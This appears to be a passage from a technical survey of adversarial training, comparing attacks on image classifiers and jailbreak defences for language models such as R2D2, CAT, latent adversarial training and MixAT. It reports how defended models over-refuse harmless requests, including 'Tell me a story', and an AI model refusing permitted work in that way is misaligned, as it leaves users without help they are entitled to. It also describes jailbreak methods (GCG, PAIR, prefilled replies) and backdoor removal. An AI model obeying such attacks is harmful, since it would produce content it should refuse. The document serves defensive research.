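The extra images came from a large collection of small web pictures without usable labels, so an ordinary classifier labelled them. With these images added, training with only two attack steps reached 53.9%, compared with 51.3% for sixteen steps without them. It also took less computation, about 60 million passes (20 million images at three passes each) compared with 170 million (10 million images at seventeen passes each).

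The number of steps still matters when data is plentiful. Going from two steps to sixteen added 4.9 points with the extra images and 3.6 without them. If that difference is real, a larger dataset increases the benefit of a stronger attack, because the network has enough examples to learn from it.

Theory suggests that the amount of training data has a large effect on robustness. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in 2018 that, in a simple statistical model of data, learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. The result holds for any training algorithm and any kind of model, so in that setting no choice of attack during training could make up for too few examples. The proof doesn't establish how large the gap is for photographs.

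The extra images also have to resemble the original ones. Gowal and colleagues made their own selections from the same collection, ranking images by how confidently a CIFAR-10 classifier recognised them. Robust accuracy rose from 57.3% with 200,000 images to 59.1% with 500,000, then fell slightly to 58.9% with a million, perhaps because the last half million were less relevant.

Larger networks helped with and without extra data, and depth helped more than width. Without extra data, a network with 46 layers beat a wider one with 28 layers by almost a percentage point, although both took about five hours to train. Gowal and colleagues combined a network of 267 million parameters with TRADES, weight averaging and a smoother activation function, and reached 57.2% under AutoAttack without extra images and 65.9% with them. They still trained with a ten-step attack, so very little of the improvement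 over the 50.8% baseline can come from a stronger attack.

Pan and Yao report that more recent leading models train on hundreds of millions of generated images, and they banned outside data from their benchmark for this reason. They warn that so many generated images may blur the boundary between training and test data and make models look more robust than they are. Training on these images also makes public rankings a poor guide to the choice of attack, because a high rank may come from a model's data, size or training method.

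Each gradient pass takes much more computation on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, so using few steps is attractive. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a robust Swin Transformer on ImageNet at ε = 4/255 with three PGD steps, but training with one step collapsed. Wong and colleagues had earlier succeeded with one step, but at ε = 2/255 and in a much shorter run. Both perturbation budgets are smaller than the 8/255 usual on CIFAR-10, so three steps may be enough on ImageNet at 4/255, even though CIFAR-10 models trained at 8/255 still improved when the number of steps rose from four to eight.

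## Robustness after training on minimal perturbations

Several groups have trained networks on examples from optimisation attacks. These networks usually do better than FGSM-trained or PGD-trained networks in the same tests, but often because the latter were trained on oversized perturbations or for a different norm. Training on minimal perturbations and PGD training give similar robust accuracy when the norm is the same and the networks are tested with AutoAttack.

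### Fine-tuning on DeepFool examples

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made an early comparison when they introduced DeepFool. They took two MNIST networks and two CIFAR-10 networks, all already trained normally, and trained them for five more epochs on perturbed images only, at half the learning rate. They trained one copy of each network on DeepFool examples and another on FGSM examples. In their comparisons, they set FGSM's ε to the smallest value that fooled the network on 90% of the images.

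*DeepFool: a simple and accurate method to fool deep neural networks* measures robustness as the average ratio of the DeepFool perturbation's ℓ2 length to the image's. Fine-tuning on DeepFool examples raised this measure by about 50% on the MNIST networks and 40% on the larger CIFAR-10 network. Fine-tuning on FGSM examples sometimes lowered it.

Fine-tuning with FGSM also reduced accuracy on clean images. The table shows the length of each attack's perturbations relative to the image, measured before fine-tuning, and the error on clean test images after fine-tuning.

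| Network | DeepFool length | FGSM length | Error, clean training | Error, DeepFool | Error, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

The FGSM perturbations were 3.5 to 5 times as long as DeepFool's, and on the MNIST LeNet they were as long as the image itself. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that this excess length reduced robustness. To check, they fine-tuned one network on DeepFool perturbations multiplied by 1, 2 or 3, and found that the larger multipliers made it less robust. In their example, the enlarged perturbations turned a 1 into something that looked like a 7 but was still labelled 1, so the network was learning from a wrong label.

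The control changes only the length of the perturbations, so it is good evidence that overlong perturbations do harm. It doesn't show that minimal ones are best, because the smallest enlargement was a doubling and because multiplying every perturbation by the same factor is different from giving every image the same budget. A factor of 2 moves an image with a margin of 0.1 by 0.2 and an image with a margin of 1 by 2, whereas PGD with a budget of 0.5 would move neither by more than 0.5.

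The comparison also doesn't test full adversarial training, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the same perturbed images in all five epochs instead of making new ones.

Another weakness is that the DeepFool paper uses DeepFool for both training and testing. The paper also fine-tunes a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples and measures its robustness with both attacks. FGSM exaggerated the improvement and missed a loss of robustness in the first epoch that DeepFool detected. DeepFool might likewise overstate the robustness of networks trained on DeepFool examples, but the paper does not test those networks with a different attack.

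### DDN training

Rony and colleagues generated new adversarial examples for every update by running 100 iterations of DDN with the current weights. They capped the ℓ2 norm of each perturbation at 2.4 on MNIST and 1.0 on CIFAR-10, and trained with the usual cross-entropy loss. They wanted each update to push the decision boundary away from the image. They acknowledge that their method lacks the theoretical guarantee of PGD training, but point out that PGD only approximates the maximum that the guarantee requires.

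The cap makes DDN training more similar to PGD training. With a cap of 1, DDN training moves an image with a margin of 0.4 just far enough to reach the decision boundary. It moves an image with a margin of 1.5 by only 1, which is also the furthest that PGD with a budget of 1 could move it. About 40% of the test images had margins above 1 on the finished CIFAR-10 network, so the two methods differ in perturbation length mainly for the other 60%.

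On CIFAR-10, Rony and colleagues trained for 200 epochs on clean images and then for 30 on DDN examples. That takes about 3,200 gradient passes per image, twice as many as 200 epochs of seven-step PGD training.

They compared their networks with those published by Mądry and colleagues. They attacked each test image with Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and 1,000 iterations of DDN, and kept the smallest successful perturbation. The lower and higher ℓ2 budgets in the table are 1.5 and 2.0 for MNIST, and 0.5 and 1.0 for CIFAR-10.

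| Data and training | Clean accuracy | Median minimal perturbation | Robust accuracy, lower budget | Robust accuracy, higher budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD | 98.5% | 1.83 | 67.3% | 38.6% |
| MNIST, DDN | 99.0% | 2.55 | 87.2% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 87.3% | 0.58 | 56.1% | 24.4% |
| CIFAR-10, DDN | 89.0% | 0.82 | 67.6% | 39.9% |

The DDN networks did better on every measure. But Mądry and colleagues had trained their networks against ℓ∞ attacks, with budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, while this test uses only ℓ2 budgets. An ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.5 can change a single pixel value by 0.5, which is 16 times the largest change used to train the PGD network on CIFAR-10. The DDN networks' advantage could therefore come entirely from being trained and tested in the same norm.

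The ranking reverses in an ℓ∞ test. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the DDN-trained network at 8/255 and measured a robust accuracy of 29.6%. In the FastAT Benchmark, a smaller network reached 44.3% after ordinary ℓ∞ PGD training.

One result that seems to contradict this rests on an overestimate. An ℓ∞ version of SuperDeepFool found a median perturbation of 0.027 on the DDN network but only 0.019 on a network by Mądry and colleagues, which would make the DDN network more robust under ℓ∞ as well. However, AutoAttack reduced the DDN network's accuracy to 45% at 6/255 (0.024), so the median margin of the images that the network classified correctly is about 0.024 or less, not 0.027.

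Using DDN for both training and testing probably did not distort the result. On the DDN-trained MNIST network, the Carlini–Wagner attack found nearly the same mean perturbation as DDN (2.52 against 2.49). A test with DeepFool alone would have favoured the PGD-trained network, where it found a mean perturbation of 4.96, against 3.94 on the DDN-trained network. But DDN found a mean of only 1.84 on the PGD-trained network, and the best of the three attacks averaged 1.69, so DeepFool had greatly overestimated that network's margins.

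### SuperDeepFool training

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues followed a similar procedure with SuperDeepFool, again using a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, and compared their network with the published DDN network. Their network had higher clean accuracy, at 90.8% against 89.0%.

They tested both networks with five minimum-norm attacks. Four of them found median perturbations of 0.71 to 0.75 on the DDN network and 1.01 to 1.06 on the SuperDeepFool network, an increase of about 40%. The fifth, FMN, found 1.43 on both, far more than the other attacks needed, so its result is weak evidence of either network's robustness. SuperDeepFool found the smallest perturbations on the network trained with it, so that network's robustness was evidently not specific to that attack.

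AutoAttack gives a more mixed picture. Each figure in the table comes from 1,000 test images.

| Test budget | DDN training | SuperDeepFool training |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 0.3 | 78.1% | 83.1% |
| ℓ2, 0.4 | 73.0% | 79.7% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 67.5% | 68.1% |
| ℓ2, 0.6 | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| ℓ∞, 6/255 | 45.0% | 47.5% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 29.6% | 38.1% |
| ℓ∞, 10/255 | 17.6% | 25.4% |

The SuperDeepFool network is ahead at every budget, but at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 it leads by only 0.6 percentage points. Its ℓ2 accuracy also falls unevenly, by 11.6 points between 0.4 and 0.5 but by only 3.4 and 4.2 points in the steps before and after, while the DDN network loses between 5 and 6 points at each step. One of the SuperDeepFool figures may be wrong, or the images may have differed between budgets.

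The SuperDeepFool network also had a cap of 2.6 instead of 1.0 and spent 60 epochs on adversarial examples instead of 30. The larger cap could explain much of the increase in median margin. Once an image's margin passes 1, DDN training lowers the loss only at a distance of 1, while SuperDeepFool training keeps pushing the boundary away from the image until the margin reaches 2.6. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues did not include a DDN run with the same cap and number of epochs, which would have separated the effect of the attack from that of the settings.

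The longer schedule didn't take more computation than DDN training, because each SuperDeepFool attack uses fewer gradients.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also measured how strongly each network's output curves around an image. The average curvature was 600 for an ordinary network, 2.86 for the DDN network and 0.73 for theirs. This fits the earlier finding that adversarial training flattens the loss surface, although the larger cap could again account for some of the difference.

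The SuperDeepFool paper does not compare its network with a PGD-trained one. It treats this comparison as unnecessary because the DDN network had already beaten the one by Mądry and colleagues, and it claims only that training with minimum-norm attacks can "potentially outperform" PGD training. But the earlier comparison was between ℓ2 training and ℓ∞ training, so it can't show that SuperDeepFool is a better training attack than ℓ2 PGD. Under ℓ∞ at 8/255, the SuperDeepFool network's 38.1% is below the 44.3% that ordinary PGD training reached in the FastAT Benchmark.

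None of these training tests used ImageNet. Ozbulak and colleagues call their ImageNet experiment "adversarial retraining", but it trained only the detectors described earlier. Those detectors don't have to recognise what a perturbed picture shows, so the experiment doesn't measure a classifier's robustness.

### Max-margin adversarial training

DDN and SuperDeepFool training rest mainly on the intuition that training on examples at the decision boundary moves the boundary away from the data. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) gave this intuition a mathematical basis in *MMA Training* (max-margin adversarial training).

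Let f be the logit of the true class minus the highest other logit, so that f is zero at the boundary. Let δ* be the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary, and let d be its length, the margin. For the ℓ2 norm, the margin changes with the weights as follows:

∇_θ d = ∇_θ f(θ, x + δ*) / ‖∇ₓ f(θ, x + δ*)‖₂

The numerator measures how much a change in the weights raises f at the boundary point. Dividing by the denominator, the slope of f there, converts that rise into a distance. If f rises by 0.1 and the slope is 2, the boundary moves 0.05 away. Since the denominator is positive, a small update that raises f at this point also widens the margin. Lowering the loss at the shortest successful perturbation has this effect.

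In the two-pixel model f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ − 2, the image (1, 1) has a margin of 0.632 and its closest boundary point is (0.4, 0.8). Suppose an update changes the constant from −2 to −1.9. This raises f at the boundary point from 0 to 0.1. The slope is √10, so by the formula the margin should grow by 0.1/√10 = 0.032. Calculating the new margin directly gives 2.1/√10 = 0.664, which is the same increase.

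The same reasoning doesn't work for a point far beyond the boundary. If the margin is 0.4 and PGD returns an example at a distance of 1, training can lower the loss at that example without moving the boundary. Ding and colleagues showed that training with a fixed budget raises a lower bound on the margin if the budget is smaller than the margin. If the budget is larger, training raises only an upper bound, which doesn't guarantee a wider margin.

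They therefore give each image its own budget, equal to its current margin, up to a maximum d_max. Images fall into three groups:

- If the network misclassifies the clean image, it trains on the clean image.
- If the margin is below d_max, it trains on the shortest successful perturbation that the attack can find.
- If the margin is already above d_max, the image adds nothing to the margin part of the loss.

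With d_max = 1, images with margins of 0.3 and 0.9 have budgets of 0.3 and 0.9 respectively, while an image with a margin of 1.6 doesn't need its margin widened further. An image's budget grows as training widens its margin.

In theory, the attack's precision matters here in a way that it doesn't in ordinary adversarial training, because if the attack misses the closest boundary point and returns one further away, the update may push back the wrong part of the boundary. But Ding and colleagues still used an attack based on PGD. It runs PGD with a trial budget, then searches along the resulting perturbation for the point where the model's answer changes.

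A larger average margin also doesn't ensure higher accuracy at a given budget. Suppose one network has margins of 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 on four images, and another has 0.2, 0.4, 1.2 and 1.4. The second has the larger average margin, 0.8 against 0.55, but at a budget of 0.5 the first classifies three images correctly and the second only two. The cap d_max limits this problem because widening a margin beyond d_max doesn't improve the training objective.

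Ding and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 47.2% for their max-margin CIFAR-10 network under ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, but Croce and Hein measured only 41.4% with AutoAttack. The network by Mądry and colleagues, trained with a fixed budget, kept 44.0% in the same evaluation.

### Friendly adversarial training

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) changes PGD training in a simpler way. Its method, friendly adversarial training, keeps the budget and the PGD steps but stops the attack at most τ steps after the network first gives a wrong answer. The value of τ starts at zero and rises during training, so the examples become harder as the network becomes more robust.

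If the network's prediction never changes, the attack runs for the full number of steps, as in ordinary PGD training. Friendly training therefore weakens the attack only on images that the network still misclassifies under attack. It doesn't search for the shortest perturbation, and PGD's path may cross the decision boundary far from the point closest to the original image.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the strongest examples can hurt training, especially early on. A PGD example of one class may lie deep among the images of another, so fitting it disrupts what the network has learned about both classes. An example just past the boundary requires a smaller correction. Stopping the attack there also takes fewer gradient passes.

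Friendly training mainly improved clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, their Wide ResNet reached 89.3% clean accuracy and 46.1% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. They compared this with the 87.3% and 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published for a similar network, so the two networks differ in more than the stopping rule. Raising the training budget to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy to 87.0% and raised accuracy under PGD to 49.9%.

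RobustBench, a public ranking by Croce and colleagues that uses AutoAttack, allows a closer comparison. On a Wide ResNet and at a budget of almost 8/255, friendly training combined with the TRADES loss has a robust accuracy of 53.5%, and ordinary TRADES training has 53.1%. Their clean accuracies are 84.5% and 84.9%, respectively. In this pair, stopping PGD early did not reduce robustness, but it did not improve clean accuracy either.

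### Comparisons in the same norm under AutoAttack

The ℓ2 ranking on RobustBench also helps supply the missing comparison between PGD and minimal-perturbation attacks. It includes two CIFAR-10 networks trained with ℓ2 PGD, one by Rice, Wong and Kolter and one by Engstrom and colleagues. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at ε = 0.5, from the ranking and from tests by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues.

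| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | RobustBench | Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (Engstrom) | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 69.2% | – |
| PGD (Rice) | ResNet-18 | 88.7% | 67.7% | 67.6% |
| DDN | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 89.1% | 66.4% | 67.5% |
| Max-margin | Wide ResNet-28-4 | 88.0% | 66.1% | 67.6% |
| SuperDeepFool | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 90.8% | – | 68.1% |

The DDN network's lead of more than 11 points over the network by Mądry and colleagues has disappeared. Both PGD-trained networks score slightly higher than the DDN network on RobustBench, although it is larger than either. The SuperDeepFool-trained network scores about one point lower than the better PGD network and has the same clean accuracy. With 1,000 test images, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the one-point difference could easily be chance.

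The max-margin network may be less robust than the table suggests. Its accuracy fell from 67.6% to 63.4% under the version of AutoAttack that includes SuperDeepFool, while the accuracy of the PGD network by Rice and colleagues did not fall. The max-margin network is also the smallest of the Wide ResNets, which may have limited its performance.

This comparison is also biased, in favour of PGD. Both PGD networks were trained with a budget of about 0.5, the same as in the test, while the DDN network was trained with a cap of 1.0 and the SuperDeepFool network with 2.6. Training with a larger limit may lower accuracy at 0.5 somewhat but raise it more at 1.0. The choice of measure can therefore matter a great deal. The SuperDeepFool network's median margin is 40% larger than the DDN network's, but its accuracy at 0.5 is only 0.6 points higher.

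Full robustness curves would help to settle this. Scionis and colleagues measured them in 2026 for 30 robust networks, including an ℓ2 PGD network by Engstrom but none from DDN, max-margin or friendly training. No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated this section's comparisons with the same network, norm and training budget for each attack.

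## Cheap and costly attacks in training language models

An attack on an image can follow the gradient freely, because a small change to the pixel values almost always gives another valid image. Text is harder to attack this way. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. An attacker can compute a gradient with respect to the embeddings, but a step along it almost never lands on the embedding of another token.

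Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A gradient step that moves the first token to (1, 0.1) gives a point that matches no token, and rounding to the nearest token undoes the step. An attacker who needs real text has to search through combinations of tokens instead. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ sequences of 20 tokens.

Adversarial training of a language model can search for adversarial text, which is slow. It can also use projected gradient descent (PGD) to perturb the embeddings or the model's internal activations, which is much faster but yields no readable text.

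Older attacks on text classifiers resembled image attacks. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) recounts that they mostly looked for changes that preserve the meaning, such as synonyms and typing errors. Attacks on chat models, often called jailbreaks, try to make a model comply with a harmful request that it would normally refuse, and the prompt can look like anything. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of harmful requests and automated attacks, points out that such attacks have no size limit. A token search therefore doesn't aim for an imperceptible change and has no minimal perturbation to find. The trainer still has to choose between an attack that takes little compute and one that resembles the attacks a deployed model will face.

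### Training on token-search examples

Mazeika and colleagues' defence, R2D2, trains a model on prompts from a token search called GCG (greedy coordinate gradient). GCG uses gradients to suggest token replacements, then runs the model on many candidates to find the one that makes a harmful reply most likely. For a model with 7 billion parameters, GCG took 20 minutes to produce one prompt on an A100 graphics processor.

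Mazeika and colleagues reduced this time by reusing prompts, an idea they took from "free" adversarial training. Their method, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 adversarial prompts. For each weight update, it draws eight, improves them with five search steps against the current model, and trains the model on them. Every 50 updates it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. The loss rewards a fixed refusal and penalises the harmful reply, and training also includes ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

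At 20 minutes per prompt, making eight new prompts for each of the 500 updates would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours. The whole run took 128 GPU-hours (16 hours on eight GPUs).

GCG succeeded on 5.9% of harmful requests against the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, which had ordinary safety training. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, which grades open-ended replies, while a comparable model without R2D2 scored 6.5.

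### Perturbing embeddings

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced the token search with ten gradient steps on the embeddings. Their method, CAT (continuous adversarial training), limits the ℓ2 length of each token's perturbation. If x is a harmful request and δ the perturbation that makes the harmful reply most likely, CAT minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

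−log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful reply | x + δ) − log p(good answer | ordinary request)

The second term can fall without limit as the probability of the harmful reply approaches zero. Models trained until this term was very low tended to stop answering harmless requests as well, so Xhonneux and colleagues almost remove its influence below a cut-off. A variant called CAPO uses a loss that discourages large changes from the model's original behaviour, and needs no ordinary conversations for training.

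"Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks" counts forward and backward passes separately. One R2D2 example takes 2,570 passes, nearly all of them forward, while one CAT example takes 20. The paper estimates that a whole training run takes 165.6 million passes for R2D2, 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. It reports that R2D2 needs 299 times as many passes as CAPO, and its estimates imply 708 times as many as CAT.

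These ratios probably overstate the saving. The R2D2 estimate uses the settings in its public code, 2,000 updates with 32 harmful prompts each, but Mazeika and colleagues describe 500 updates with eight. The settings they describe would give about 10 million runs, roughly 45 times CAT's total. A GPU can also evaluate many candidate prompts at once, and a forward run takes less time than a backward one. *MixAT* (2025), which introduces a later defence, reports training costs of $192 for R2D2 and $20 for CAT on models of the same size.

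On Mistral 7B, CAT cut the success rate of GCG, a token search attack, from 87.5% to 17.5%, but it cut PAIR's only from 90% to 77.5%. Fine-tuning with the CAPO loss but without an attack gave almost no robustness, so the perturbations were necessary.

Xhonneux and colleagues also tried CAPO with a single attack step on Gemma, a model with 2 billion parameters. GCG then succeeded on 7.5% of requests, compared with 17.5% after ten-step training and 70% before CAPO training. Those rates are three and seven successes out of 40 requests for single-step and ten-step training, too few to show that one step is better. They tested the single-step model only with GCG, so they could have missed a collapse like the one in image classifiers. A multi-step embedding attack might reveal it.

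### Perturbing internal activations

Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations inside the network instead of its input. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used it to protect models against failures the developer has no examples of. Their perturbations only pushed the model away from the right answer. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) pushed the model towards a particular harmful reply. They hoped that perturbing deeper layers, which represent more abstract features, would let training remove a harmful ability instead of suppressing it.

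They ran PGD at four layers spread through the network, with a separate ℓ2 limit for each, and perturbed only the positions of the prompt. They combined this with embedding perturbations and refusal training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests without an attack. On Llama 3 8B, the attack success rates were:

| Attack | No extra training | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
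|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The Llama 3 experiment has no version with embedding perturbations alone, so it doesn't show how much the latent perturbations added.

The combined method needed nine times as many runs as refusal training by their count, while R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many. But R2D2 used only about 36 times as many GPU-hours as the combined method, which again suggests that run counts exaggerate the savings.

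Sheshadri and colleagues also used latent attacks to remove backdoors without knowing their triggers, and to make models forget dangerous knowledge in biology and computer security. Retraining on two examples recovered 75% of the lost performance after ordinary unlearning and 60% after unlearning with latent attacks, so unlearning evidently left much of the knowledge in the models. They warn that the method is sensitive to the choice of layers, data and perturbation size.

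### Combining text and embedding attacks

MixAT trains on harmful requests, and in half of the training batches a language model has paraphrased them with one of 40 persuasion strategies. It then perturbs the embeddings of both the paraphrased and the plain requests with the CAT attack. The paraphrases need no token search, and generating them cost less than a dollar per run.

Its developers tested several defences on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench. The table shows results for Zephyr 7B. "Any attack" is the share of requests for which at least one of seven attacks succeeded, counting the plain request as an attack. XSTest is a set of 250 harmless requests that over-cautious models tend to refuse. To preserve usefulness, one latent version fine-tunes on ordinary data and the other penalises changes to the model's outputs on such data.

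| Training | GCG | PAIR | Any attack | XSTest requests answered | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% | – |
| R2D2 | 0.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% | $192 |
| CAT | 5.0% | 42.5% | 70.0% | 50.8% | $20 |
| Latent, fine-tuning | 20.0% | 27.5% | 52.5% | 38.4% | $8 |
| Latent, penalty | 45.0% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 93.2% | $8 |
| Paraphrases only | 55.0% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% | $9 |
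| MixAT | 12.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% | $11 |
| MixAT with GCG | 2.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 56.4% | $80 |

Training on paraphrases alone left the model vulnerable to token search, and training on embedding perturbations alone left it vulnerable to rewritten requests. Most of the benefit came from using both kinds of attack. When a variant alternated between them without perturbing the paraphrases, at least one attack succeeded on 22.5% of requests, compared with 15% for MixAT, a difference of only three requests.

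MixAT used less GPU time than CAT because it trained for 300 updates instead of 760, although each of its updates used about 1.5 times as much. Adding GCG examples to a tenth of the training mix increased GPU time more than sevenfold but improved robustness to GCG.

Fresh attacks mattered here too. When MixAT's developers made all the examples on the original model and never renewed them, the any-attack rate rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B. (The Zephyr baseline appears as 12.5% in this comparison and 15% in the main results.)

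The latent results may understate what the method can do. The developers had to train the Zephyr versions themselves because no published ones existed. On Llama 3, the published latent model had an any-attack rate of 40%, but the one they trained with the official code had a worse rate of 67.5%.

### From embedding perturbations to text attacks

Robustness to embedding perturbations carries over well to token search but poorly to rewritten requests. The MixAT experiments show this on four models:

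| Model | GCG, before and after CAT | PAIR, before and after CAT |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 85.0% → 5.0% | 97.5% → 42.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.5% → 7.5% | 67.5% → 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.0% → 5.0% | 82.5% → 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70.0% → 12.5% | 97.5% → 65.0% |

The PAIR figures are less reliable than the GCG figures. For the R2D2 model, Xhonneux and colleagues report a PAIR success rate of 40% in their text and 60% in their results table, while *MixAT* reports 7.5%. For CAT on Zephyr, Xhonneux and colleagues report 10% and *MixAT* reports 42.5%. The two papers therefore rank the defences in opposite order against PAIR, although both used 40 HarmBench requests.

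Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what such a correlation would give with only four data points, and all of the data came from versions of Gemma. The correlation also gives no evidence about attacks that rewrite the whole request.

It is not obvious why training on embedding perturbations should protect a model against text attacks. In Xhonneux's 7B models, the limit on perturbations was 5% to 7.5% of the average embedding length. Two embeddings of average length at right angles are 1.4 times that length apart, about 19 to 28 times the limit. The permitted perturbations therefore probably cover very few token replacements, and the protection must come from some broader change in the model.

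In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) offer a partial explanation. They study a simplified transformer whose prompt contains solved regression problems and one unsolved problem. Training perturbs the embeddings of the solved problems, while the test attack alters the last few solved problems in the original input. They prove an upper limit on the error under attack that falls as the training perturbations grow.

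The test attack resembles a token search that adds text to the end of a prompt, so the theory fits the GCG results better than the PAIR results. The theory is also about linear regression, which is very different from refusing a harmful request.

The proof also shows that the embedding matrix matters. If it stretches some directions strongly, a small change to the input becomes a large change to the embedding, which may exceed what the model saw in training. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty for uneven stretching. They report a better balance between robustness and usefulness than CAT on six language models under six attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) also refines CAT and CAPO, by giving more weight to the harder adversarial examples in each batch.

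Training against one kind of attack also gives limited protection against others in models that score text, such as those that rank search results. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) finds that neither PGD nor token-search training reliably helps against attacks that inject extra content into a text. Training on injected content works best against these attacks but usually helps less against word replacements. The exception was reward models, which score other language models' replies during training. For them, injection training helped more against word replacements than PGD training did.

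### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so robustness figures mean little without a test on harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 such requests in the same commanding style as HarmBench's harmful ones. The R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of them and refused even "Tell me a story". It accepted the same request when they phrased it politely, and it also accepted some harmful requests phrased politely. The model had apparently learned to refuse the commanding style as well as harmful content.

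Standard benchmarks had missed these refusals because their questions usually lack the formatting that marks a conversation. When Xhonneux and colleagues added that formatting to 5,700 MMLU questions, R2D2 refused 308, their own version of Zephyr refused 217, and the original Zephyr refused none.

Later results show that cheaper attacks don't avoid the problem. *MixAT* gives the share of XSTest requests answered and the accuracy on MMLU:

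| Model | XSTest, no defence | XSTest, CAT | XSTest, MixAT | MMLU, no defence | MMLU, MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 98.8% | 50.8% | 74.0% | 56.2% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.0% | 48.4% | 40.0% | 60.8% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.2% | 52.4% | 40.4% | 77.7% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 98.8% | 42.0% | 47.2% | 81.1% | 80.7% |

MMLU scores hardly changed, but three of the four MixAT models refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSTest. The MixAT paper describes the method's balance between robustness and usefulness as better than that of earlier methods. That is fair for Zephyr, but on Llama 3 and the smaller Qwen model, part of MixAT's gain in robustness over CAT came with more refusals of harmless requests. However, XSTest is deliberately hard, and the same models answered 85% to 97.5% of Xhonneux's 40 simpler requests.

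Developers can adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness after training. MixAT trains a small set of additional weights, called a LoRA adapter, and multiplying these by a number below one weakens their effect. On Zephyr, factors between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness.

Over-refusal may be less of a problem for models that don't hold conversations. The search and reward models in the 2026 experiments return a score for every text, so they cannot refuse. They could be trained adversarially without losing performance on ordinary inputs.
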